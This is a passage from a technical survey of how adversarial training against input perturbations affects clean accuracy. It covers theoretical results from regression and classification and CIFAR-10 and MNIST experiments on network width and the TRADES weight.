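$$\frac{S_{\text{quadratic}}}{r^2} \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{2q^2}{a^2}\Big).$$

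Adversarial training raises the loss on clean data less for the linear model than for the quadratic model when $a^2 < 2\sigma^2/3$. When the linear trend is weak, the quadratic model's loss rises a lot because even slight curvature changes the direction of the slope considerably from one input to the next. If both models also have an intercept, as they usually would in practice, the range widens to $a^2 < 2\sigma^2$.

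The table gives the cost divided by $r^2$ for noise of variance 1, without the small-$q$ approximation.

| Curvature $q$ | Linear model | Quadratic model, $a=0.5$ | Quadratic model, $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| 0.1 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.648 |
| 0.3 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.686 |
| 1 | 1.966 | 0.665 | 0.695 |

At $q = 0.1$, the linear model has the smaller increase in clean loss if $a$ is 0.5 and the larger increase if $a$ is 1. The second part of the theorem implies that the linear model has the smaller increase in both cases, since its condition holds for every $q$ below about 0.216 and doesn't involve the linear coefficients. The case $a=1$ is therefore a counterexample, and more data would not remove it.

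So Deng and colleagues' broader claim that a more flexible class can have the higher sensitivity still holds, but the effect is small here. For any $a$ and $q$, adversarial training raises the quadratic model's clean loss by at most about a tenth more than it would with no curvature, while the rise in the linear model's clean loss has no upper limit. Lower sensitivity also does not make up for the linear model's worse fit. Before any adversarial training, its clean loss is higher than the quadratic model's by $3q^2$, or 0.03 at $q=0.1$. With $a = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.1, its lower sensitivity reduces that gap by about 0.0001.

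### Classifiers of any shape

Morris and colleagues removed the restriction on the model class. They treat a two-class classifier as a region of the input space, made up of the inputs it assigns to class 1. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, is the region where class 1 is more likely than class 0. The adversarial classifier minimises the share of inputs that an attacker with radius $r$ can get misclassified. Morris and colleagues measured how far apart these two regions can be using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of one region to the nearest point of the other.

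They proved that, within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times $r$ if the boundary of the Bayes region is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt r$ if it has corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $r^{1/(d+2)}$ for $d$ inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that quantity barely shrinks as $r$ falls, so the earlier bound put almost no limit on the distance.

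The two rates come from a cutting argument. Suppose the adversarial region bulges a distance $D$ beyond the Bayes boundary. Cutting a ball out of the bulge corrects the labels there, with a benefit proportional to $D$, because the classes differ more in likelihood further from the boundary. But the cut also creates new boundary, and inputs near it are open to attack, which adds a penalty of about $r$ divided by the ball's radius. Next to a corner, the ball can't be much larger than the bulge, so the penalty is about $r/D$, and cutting helps whenever $D$ is well above $\sqrt r$. Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so the penalty is about $r$, and cutting helps whenever $D$ is well above $r$. No cut can improve the adversarial classifier, because it is already optimal, so its bulges can extend at most about $\sqrt r$ next to a corner and about $r$ next to a smooth boundary.

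Moving the boundary changes the clean error only for inputs between the old boundary and the new one, and only to the extent that one class is more common there than the other. The two classes are equally likely at the Bayes boundary, so mislabelling a thin strip beside it adds little error. If the strip has width $w$, the difference between the class densities within it is at most proportional to $w$, so the extra error is at most proportional to $w^2$. The distance bounds therefore give an extra clean error of order $r^2$ for a smooth boundary and of order $r$ for one with corners, again within a bounded region.

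A one-dimensional example shows how little the clean error can rise when the boundary moves. Suppose 70% of inputs belong to class 0, with mean −1, and 30% to class 1, with mean 1, both Gaussian with variance 1. The Bayes boundary is at 0.424. Under attack, the best boundary is at $0.424/(1-r)$, because an attacker who can shift each input by up to $r$ in effect moves each class mean $r$ closer to the other. For $r = 0.1$, the boundary moves by 0.047 and the clean error rises by 0.02 percentage points from 13.87%. For $r = 0.2$, the boundary moves by 0.106 and the error rises by 0.11 points. If the classes were of equal size, the boundary would stay at zero and adversarial training would not raise the clean error.

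These bounds describe what happens as the radius shrinks while the data stays the same, so they do not contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues. They are not very informative unless the radius is small relative to the separation between the classes. In the example with 10,000 weak features, even a radius of 0.06 is as large as the gap between the two class means in each weak feature. The bounds' constants can also grow with the number of inputs.

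The theorem also requires the combined density of the two classes to be positive everywhere, and the difference between their densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The reliable feature in Tsipras and colleagues' data takes only two values, so the data fails the first requirement. Photographs probably fail it too, since almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Morris and colleagues extend the theorem to finite samples, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

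### A cost that no classifier avoids

In the one-dimensional example, adversarial training raises the loss on clean data at least slightly, whatever the model class. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that an increase of this kind remains in a family of problems with many inputs, even with unlimited training data.

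The model is a simplified transformer with linear attention layers. It learns in context, which means that it receives a series of labelled examples followed by an unlabelled query and must classify the query without changing its parameters. In each task, the two classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The tasks differ only by a random rotation. The examples are clean, but an attacker may move the query by an ℓ2 distance of up to $r$.

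Kumano's theorem assumes infinitely many training tasks, infinitely many examples in each, and a network with enough layers. The radius must be smaller than the length of $\mu$, since otherwise the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes. Under these conditions, adversarial training raises the clean error by a fixed positive amount whenever $\mu$ has components along directions with at least two different variances. If all those directions have the same variance, adversarial training does not raise the clean error, which matches the result of Mehrabi and colleagues for uncorrelated features of equal variance.

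A richer model would not help, because the best robust classifier *of any kind* is linear for this data. Its weights are

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the radius. On clean data, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which favour directions with low variance even if the class means are close together there. An attacker can exploit exactly those directions, since a short move covers the distance between the means. Raising $\tau$ reduces their weight, as ridge regression does.

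One example has two features with means of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 0.1. The best clean classifier gives the second feature five times the weight of the first, and its clean error is 3.1%. At a radius of 0.5, the best robust classifier gives the second feature only 1.4 times the weight. This lowers the robust error from 30.6% to 22.1% but raises the clean error to 6.1%. At a radius of 0.1, the clean error rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Clean error rises at every positive radius, but very little when the radius is small, as we would expect from the distance bounds for smooth boundaries.

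Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention to classify photographs from pairs of classes unseen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the average clean accuracy over five runs from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs. These experiments use finite data and a different kind of attention, so they illustrate the conflict but do not test the theorem.

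### Is robust error the wrong target?

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the definition of robust error. The usual definition compares the model's prediction at the perturbed input $x'$ with the true label probabilities at the *original* input $x$. Those probabilities normally change from one input to the next, so even a model that predicts them exactly makes errors by this definition. Adversarial training therefore makes the model's probabilities smoother than the true ones.

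Their alternative, called SCORE, compares the prediction at $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(y\mid x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)\Big],$$

where the maximum is over inputs within the attack budget and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true probabilities minimise this quantity and the clean loss at once, so the conflict disappears for any class flexible enough to represent them. The same idea works in regression: in the earlier example with $y = x + w$, the best slope under attack would remain 1 if the target moved with $x$.

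Nobody can compute SCORE on real data, because the true probabilities are unknown. Pang and colleagues showed that if a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant $C$. This constant is the average amount by which the true probabilities can change within the budget. Lowering the usual robust error therefore helps at first, but reducing it below $C$ makes the model too smooth. In practice, they replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities, which gave better results than proper distances.

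The gains were modest in a plain comparison. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, the new loss lowered clean accuracy after PGD training from 82.5% to 82.1% and raised robust accuracy from 48.4% to 49.4%. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which a weight $\beta$ sets the emphasis on robustness, it raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.4%.

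A wider network trained with a million generated images reached a clean accuracy of 88.6% at $\beta = 3$, against 86.0% for an earlier method, and its robust accuracy was slightly higher. Most of the gain in clean accuracy came with the smaller $\beta$, since the new loss reached only 86.6% at $\beta = 6$. Reducing $\beta$ from 3 to 2 raised clean accuracy by another 0.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.8. The conflict between clean and robust accuracy is milder in these models but remains. Pang and colleagues accept this and attribute it to limited data.

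Their argument is convincing where a perturbation changes the true probabilities but leaves the most likely label the same. If this holds for every perturbation within the budget, the Bayes classifier makes the fewest errors with or without an attack, even under the usual definition, and the remaining cost comes from requiring the probabilities to stay constant as well as the labels. This may also help explain why Croce and colleagues found so many robust classifiers underconfident.

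Pang and colleagues argue that SCORE needs no new test of robustness, but they assume that the most likely label never changes within the attack budget. This assumption fails in the problems for which researchers have proved that a conflict exists. Gaussian classes overlap, so some inputs always lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to move them across it. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack changes the most likely label of nearly every input. SCORE would count a classifier as correct when it changed its prediction to the new label.

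Whether redefining robust error is reasonable depends on what the perturbation represents. If a person's height really changes, a prediction of their weight should change too. But a spammer who adds innocent words to a message is still sending spam, and a filter that lets the message through because most messages with those words are harmless has made a mistake. For attacks like this, the original label is still correct, and the new definition doesn't stop adversarial training from raising the loss on clean data.

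## Limited data and overparametrised models

Adversarial training can raise the loss on clean data even when the same model is best with and without the attack. This happens when data is scarce, because many models fit the training examples and adding perturbed copies changes which one training selects. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that photographs are such a case, because people still recognise the perturbed images and deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they enlarged the training set. This trend suggests the gap could vanish with unlimited data, but the dataset is too small to confirm it.

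### Correctly labelled points that make the fit worse

Raghunathan and colleagues explain the effect with a noiseless linear regression with three inputs. The true coefficients are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit this example. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest one, called the minimum-norm interpolant. Here that is (0, 0, 1), so only the first coefficient is wrong.

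We now add the point (1, 1, 0). Its true target is also 1, so it is a correctly labelled perturbation of the first example. To fit both points, the first two coefficients must add up to 1, and the shortest solution is (½, ½, 1). The first coefficient is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was right before, is now wrong.

With uncorrelated inputs, the clean loss is the sum of the squared coefficient errors, each multiplied by the variance of its input. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the extra point raises the clean loss from 1 to 2.75. If both variances are 1, it lowers the clean loss from 1 to 0.5. With these true coefficients, the extra point raises the clean loss whenever the second input's variance is more than three times that of the first.

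The perturbation doesn't have to be large. The point (0.01, 0.01, 0.99) also has a target of 1, and fitting it exactly leads to the same model.

For the general case, let $v$ be the part of the true coefficient vector that the extra points newly determine, and $w$ the part that stays undetermined. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the extra points lower the clean loss by

$$v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v .$$

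The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example they are 2.75 and −4.5. The second term is zero if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, because $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular. It is also zero if the training data and the extra points together determine every coefficient, since $w$ is then zero. So the harm arises because minimum-norm interpolation treats all directions alike, while the clean loss weights them by variance.

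A curve-fitting example shows how adding perturbed points to the training data can raise clean loss. The true function is a staircase, and a cubic spline fitted to a few samples is nearly a straight line, which predicts well. Adding perturbed points forces the spline to follow the flat steps near the samples. The smoothest spline that does so predicts badly in the tails, where there is little data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that clean loss can rise by a large amount only if the norm of the true coefficients exceeds that of the ordinary fit's coefficients by a correspondingly large amount, as it does for the staircase.

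This attack is more restricted than the ℓ2 attacks on linear regression above. An ℓ2 attacker can move an input in any direction, so only a model whose coefficients are all zero gives the same prediction at every perturbed point. Here, the attacker moves inputs only in directions in which the true function is constant, and a useful model can fit every perturbed point exactly.

### Robust self-training

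Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training. Three groups, one of which included Raghunathan, had introduced it in 2019 to improve robustness. The method first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label extra unlabelled inputs. It then adversarially trains a new model on both sets.

In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this amounts to taking the models that fit the labelled data and give the same predictions under the perturbations, then choosing the one whose predictions are closest on average to the ordinary model's. In the three-input example, the chosen model has coefficients (10/11, 1/11, 1). Its clean loss is 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.75 for the model fitted to the extra point. Its robust loss is also 0.09, because the perturbation doesn't change its predictions.

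Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in this setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean loss than the ordinary model. The models that meet the constraints form a flat set containing the true model, and robust self-training picks the one nearest to the ordinary model. Moving from a point outside a flat set to the nearest point inside it never increases the distance to any point in the set, including the true model. Distance here is the average squared difference in predictions, so the distance to the true model is the clean loss. Measuring this distance requires the unlabelled inputs, because they show how much inputs vary in each direction.

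The theorem's assumptions hold only approximately for photographs, so the CIFAR-10 results are a separate test. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same wide network throughout, with 500,000 unlabelled images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 84.0% | 55.4% |
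| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training (PGD) | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training (TRADES) | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD, robust self-training reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4. But the unlabelled images also help ordinary training. Robust self-training was 4.6 points less accurate on clean data than ordinary self-training with the same images, so over half of the original loss remains. The labels from the ordinary model also seem to matter, since a method that used the extra images only to make predictions stable under perturbation had a clean accuracy of 83.2%.

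At small budgets, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training at every labelled-set size. It also helped with rotations and small shifts of the image. Training on the worst of ten such changes raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Regression with about as many parameters as examples

In Raghunathan and colleagues' example, adversarial training did harm because data was scarce, but when the targets are noisy, scarce data can make it help instead. Javanmard and colleagues calculated the clean loss exactly for linear regression with $n$ examples, $p$ independent standard normal features and an ℓ2 attack of radius $r$. They let $n$ and $p$ grow with a fixed ratio $\delta = n/p$. The true coefficient vector has length $V$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the targets are scaled so that both stay constant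 as $p$ grows.

Ordinary least squares does badly when $\delta$ is near 1. Above 1, its clean loss is $\sigma^2\delta/(\delta-1)$, which is 1.11 times the noise variance with ten examples per parameter, but 11 times with 1.1. Below 1, the minimum-norm exact fit has a clean loss of

$$\sigma^2 + V^2(1-\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The second term comes from the directions that the data leaves undetermined, and the third from fitting the noise. With $V=\sigma=1$ and two parameters per example, the total loss is 2.5, compared with 2 for a model that always predicts zero. At small radii, adversarial training returns the same exact fit to the training data, so the lack of any measured increase in clean loss doesn't show that the model is good.

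To find the clean loss after adversarial training, Javanmard and colleagues had to deal with a training problem that contains a random matrix $X$ of $n\times p$ numbers. They rewrote it as a minimisation over the coefficient error $z$ and a maximisation over a vector $u$ with one entry per example. The matrix then appears only in the product $u^\top X z$. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem permits the replacement

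$$u^\top X z \;\longrightarrow\; \|z\|\,g^\top u + \|u\|\,h^\top z,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are independent vectors of standard normal numbers. The remaining terms must be convex in $z$ and concave in $u$. The new problem is far simpler but has the same solution length $\|z\|$ in the limit, and for these features the clean loss is $\sigma^2+\|z\|^2$.

Optimising over the directions of the vectors then leaves a min-max problem in five numbers. At its solution all the slopes are zero, which gives equations in which each unknown depends on the others. These are often called fixed-point equations, because one can solve them by guessing values, substituting them and repeating until they stop changing. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the theory.

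When there are fewer examples than parameters, the clean loss falls as the radius grows from zero to a moderate size, and it falls fastest when $\delta$ is close to 1. With more examples than parameters, it still falls at first, but less. With ten examples per parameter and $V=\sigma=1$, the clean loss is almost level at first and rises from a radius of about 0.15. As the number of examples per parameter grows without limit, adversarial training reaches the best possible trade-off between clean and robust loss.

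The clean loss also shows double descent. As the number of parameters grows, the loss rises to a peak near one parameter per example and then falls again. A stronger attack moves the peak towards more parameters per example.

Adversarial training lowers the clean loss here because it shrinks coefficients that have fitted noise, much as ridge regression does. The benefit depends on comparing it with a weak baseline. All directions are equivalent in this setting, so ridge regression with the best penalty has a clean loss at least as low.

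Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training leaves an exact fit unchanged up to a threshold radius. This is compatible with the results above because the threshold, which depends on the single training example that is hardest to fit, disappears in the limit that Javanmard and colleagues study. For Gaussian data it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is slow enough that it still matters for real datasets. With 500 examples, 1,000 features and $V=\sigma=1$, it is about 0.24.

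### When more data widens the gap

The gap in clean loss between adversarial and ordinary training approaches the sensitivity as the training set grows, but it may be smaller when the training set is small. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a simple classification problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each feature is Gaussian with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model is linear with every weight between −1 and 1, the loss is $-y\,w^\top x$, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of $r$.

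If $r$ is greater than $\mu$, the gap grows with every added example and approaches a positive limit. If $r$ is less than $\mu$, the gap first grows, then shrinks to zero. The number of examples needed before it starts shrinking is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2\log\frac{1}{1-r/\mu},$$

so it can be made as large as one likes by choosing $r$ close enough to $\mu$.

Chen and colleagues' proof contains a mistake, but these conclusions still hold. Let $u$ be the average of $yx$ over the training examples, for one feature. Ordinary training maximises $wu$ and sets the weight $w$ to 1 or −1, according to the sign of $u$. Adversarial training maximises $wu - r|w|$, which gives the same weight if $|u|$ exceeds $r$ and zero otherwise. Their formula gives a full-size weight with the wrong sign when $|u|$ is less than $r$. Correcting this halves the limiting gap under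 a strong attack, from $2\mu$ to $\mu$ per feature.

With the corrected solution and $\mu=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $r=0.9$, the gap for one feature is 0.03 with one example, 0.32 with ten, 0.31 with a hundred and 0.06 with a thousand. Ordinary training needs only a few dozen examples to get the sign of $u$ right, whereas adversarial training needs enough examples to distinguish an average of 1 from an average of 0.9.

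Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, used the same model to study how the clean loss itself changes with more data. They report that it falls steadily under a weak attack, eventually rises under a strong one, and falls, rises and falls again under an attack slightly weaker than $\mu$. Their proof uses the same faulty formula, and the correction matters more here because it removes the third case. With the right solution, the clean loss falls with every added example whenever $r$ is less than $\mu$.

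Under a strong attack, more data still raises the clean loss. With $r=1.5$ and the other values as before, the clean loss is −0.30 with one example, −0.21 with ten and −0.01 with a hundred. The best weight against this attack is zero, and more data brings the model's weight closer to that value.

Min and colleagues also ran simulations with other losses, which don't depend on the faulty formula. For a one-dimensional classifier judged by its number of mistakes, with $\mu = \sigma = 1$, the clean error rose and then fell as training data increased, for radii between 0.7 and 1.0. In a one-dimensional linear regression, more data started to hurt at a radius between 0.6 and 0.8. For a support vector machine with two features, it started to hurt between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the class means were 1 away from zero in each feature.

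They also proved a result for a deliberately artificial problem in which each column contains two points, one just above a line and one just below it. The classifier separates the points correctly before it has seen any data. When the attack is strong enough, a training point pushes the boundary past the other point in its column, which is then misclassified. Each newly observed column therefore adds mistakes.

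In most of these examples, more data hurts only when the attack is about as large as the difference between the classes. Imperceptible changes to photographs are probably much smaller than that, which fits the shrinking gap on CIFAR-10.

### Adding parameters

Much of the exact theory of overparametrised models, including the two results below, concerns robust loss and does not measure how much adversarial training raises clean loss. In *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, Hassani and Javanmard analysed regression with random features, which is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. They found that a large excess of parameters can raise the robust loss even after adversarial training. Donhauser and colleagues showed in 2021 that for linear regression and classification, fitting the training data exactly can give a higher robust loss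 than a regularised fit, even when the data contains no noise.

Clean and robust error are easier to connect in linear classification. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, studied Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on which side of a true boundary they fall. In the limit of many input dimensions and examples, fixed-point equations give the length of the fitted weight vector and its alignment with the true weight vector. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, the clean error is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. They compute the robust error with a formula by Tanner and colleagues that depends on the same quantities.

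For this data, the true weights minimise both the clean error and the robust error under an ℓ2 attack, so any increase in clean error from adversarial training must come from limited data.

Vilucchio and colleagues also distinguish attacks that change the true label from consistent attacks, which move the input parallel to the true boundary and so leave the label unchanged. A consistent attack can succeed only because the fitted boundary is tilted relative to the true one. Under an ℓ2 budget, it is exactly as effective as an unrestricted attack with $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the radius. With an alignment of $\rho = 0.9$, the clean error is 14%. An unrestricted attacker who can move an input by half the standard deviation of one feature raises the error to 41%, but a consistent attacker with the same budget raises it only to about 25%. More data improves the alignment and reduces all these errors,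 but the alignment stays imperfect at any fixed number of examples per input dimension.

To study overparametrisation, they gave the classifier a transformed, noisy version of the inputs with an adjustable number of features. They measured the total error under consistent attacks and the part of it caused by the attack. The difference between the two is the clean error. Over the range they plotted, adding features reduced the total error and slightly increased the part caused by the attack, so the clean error fell. For logistic loss and ℓ2 attacks, they proved that both trends eventually reverse, so the clean error rises again with a vast excess of features. These clean errors are all for adversarially trained models, so working out how much adversarial training raised them would also require the clean error of an ordinarily trained model with the same features.

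### The first-order term in the small-budget formula

The small-budget formula for sensitivity leaves out the first-order term that appears with limited data, when the population loss still has a slope at the fitted parameters. Javanmard and colleagues calculated this term for $\delta$ greater than 1:

$$L(\hat\theta_r) \approx \frac{\sigma^2\delta}{\delta-1} \;-\; 2\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{\sigma^3\,\delta^{3/2}}{(\delta-1)^2\sqrt{\sigma^2+V^2(\delta-1)}}\;r ,$$

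where $\hat\theta_r$ is the model that adversarial training fits to the sample. The minus sign means that a sufficiently weak attack always lowers the clean loss. Noise makes the fitted coefficient vector too long, with an average squared length of $V^2+\sigma^2/(\delta-1)$, and adversarial training shortens it.

For $V=\sigma=1$, the formula gives these values:

| Examples per parameter | Clean loss, ordinary training | Initial change per unit of radius |
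|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.00 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 1.11 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 1.01 | −0.016 |

The small-budget formula, on the other hand, predicts an *increase* of $(2/\pi)\sigma^2r^2$ for this regression. When there are many examples per parameter, the increase and the first-order reduction cancel at a radius of about

$$r \approx 2.5\,\frac{\sigma}{V}\,\frac{p}{n}.$$

Below this radius, the small-budget formula has the wrong sign. With 100 examples per parameter and $V=\sigma=1$, the radius is about 0.025. The formula is therefore useful only when the budget is small enough for the expansion to hold but well above the ratio of parameters to examples. With ten examples per parameter, almost no budget meets both conditions.

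When a model has more parameters than examples, the formula breaks down altogether because of the flat directions and zero residuals described earlier. Penalising the parameters solves both problems, but the population loss still has a slope at the fitted parameters. The adversarial influence function can still predict the parameter shift $\Delta$ in a penalised model such as Deng and colleagues' kernel regression. One could then estimate the change in clean loss as $g^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss measured on held-out examples. This estimate can be negative.

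## Capacity in deep networks: what experiments show

No exact formula gives how much adversarial training raises a deep network's loss on clean data, so researchers train networks of different sizes and compare their clean accuracy. Most of these experiments vary the width, which is the number of filters in each layer of an image classifier. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Wider networks lose less clean accuracy to adversarial training. It is less clear how much of this comes from learning to resist attacks in general and how much from memorising how to resist attacks on the training images.

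### Narrow and wide networks

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-10 that were identical except that one was ten times wider. They trained both against PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Drop | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 92.7% | 79.4% | 13.3 points | 43.7% |
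| Wide | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 points | 45.8% |

The extra width raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points under ordinary training and by 7.9 points under adversarial training. The wide network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly, with an average cross-entropy of 0.02, compared with 1.11 for the narrow network. However, its accuracy on attacked test images was only 2.1 points higher.

They also trained both networks against a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step along the signs of the gradient. Clean accuracy fell by only 5.3 points in the narrow network and 4.9 in the wide one, but both networks misclassified every test image under PGD. A small drop in clean accuracy may therefore mean only that the training attack was too weak.

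The MNIST experiments started with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its size, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 of the pixel range. The smallest networks, mentioned earlier, collapsed into predicting one fixed class. A collapsed network is right about one time in ten, so if ordinary training reaches 90%, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 80 points. In a network with 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

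The robust loss can explain the collapse. A network that gives every digit a probability of one tenth, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy of 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can't get its robust loss below 2.30 by using the image, it minimises that loss by ignoring the image.

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, saw the same collapse in a similar series of networks. Networks with up to 8 and 16 filters failed, while the next size up learned to classify over 99% of attacked training images correctly. The change came at about the same size in the earlier experiment. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read from that experiment's plot that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters.

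### A weight on robustness

Plain adversarial training leaves no room to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance adjustable. They split the robust error into the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong without an attack and the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

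$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the input $x$, and $D$ measures how much two such lists differ, usually by the KL divergence. The label appears only in the first term. The second term penalises any change in the prediction, even if the prediction was wrong to begin with. The weight $\beta$ sets how much that penalty counts. (Zhang and colleagues' own notation for $\beta$ is $1/\lambda$, while some later papers call the same weight $\lambda$.)

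A small example from the paper shows the effect of the weight $\beta$. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in strips as wide as the attack radius. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors but fails on every attacked input. One that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES tends towards the classifier that follows the strips as $\beta$ goes to zero, and towards the constant one as $\beta$ grows.

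On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 in an 18-layer network lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6%. In a much wider 34-layer network, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6%. The larger network gained 2.0 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and the smaller one gained 1.1. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point when Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ fiftyfold.

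### Width and stable predictions

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at three widths, with six values of $\beta$ and three runs of each. Besides accuracy, they measured perturbation stability, the share of test images whose prediction the attack doesn't change, whether or not that prediction is correct. Robust accuracy is the share of images whose prediction is both correct and stable.

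The table gives their results at $\beta=6$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for their wide network. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Width factor | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Stable | Stable but wrong | Stable, among correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% | 21.5% | 62.7% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 68.3% | 13.8% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% | 13.1% | 63.8% |

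Stability falls as width grows, and Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. The last two columns suggest a weaker conclusion for TRADES, because much of the narrow network's stability came from images that it got wrong with or without an attack. Among correctly classified images, the wider networks were slightly more stable. The evidence for the conclusion is stronger with plain adversarial training, where stability among correctly classified images fell from 62.1% at width 1 to 58.5% at width 10.

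Their explanation involves the local Lipschitz constant, here the steepest slope of the loss within the attack radius. An attack can raise the loss by at most this slope times the radius. For very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training, they prove that the slope is at most proportional to the square root of width times depth. This bound allows the slope to grow with width but doesn't show that it does. Better evidence comes from their measurements during adversarial training, where the largest slope found along the attack's path was generally greater in wider networks.

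Robust accuracy was highest at $\beta = 9$ for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. The smaller loss of clean accuracy in wider networks helps explain why they did best with a larger $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 6 to 21 made predictions about five or six points more stable at every width, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 points at width 1, 5.2 at width 5 and 3.2 at width 10. The lost correct answers therefore outweighed the added stability at a smaller $\beta$ in the narrow network than in the wide one.

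At width 10, using $\beta=6$ instead of $\beta=18$ lowered robust accuracy by 2.25 points. Someone who tunes $\beta$ on a small network and reuses it on a large one may therefore wrongly conclude that extra width doesn't help. Searching for the best $\beta$ at width 10 took six training runs and 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues devised a faster method, which records the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness term in a well-tuned thin network. While a wide network trains, the method raises $\beta$ whenever the ratio falls below the recorded value. At width 10 it settled on $\beta=16.4$ and matched the search's robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours.

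### Estimating the drop at each width

Mądry and colleagues' narrow and wide networks have width factors of 1 and 10, so their accuracies after ordinary training (92.7% and 95.2%) can serve as rough baselines for Wu and colleagues' results. Small differences in depth and training recipe could shift the estimates by about a percentage point.

| Training method | Drop, width 1 | Drop, width 10 | Robust accuracy, width 1 | Robust accuracy, width 10 |
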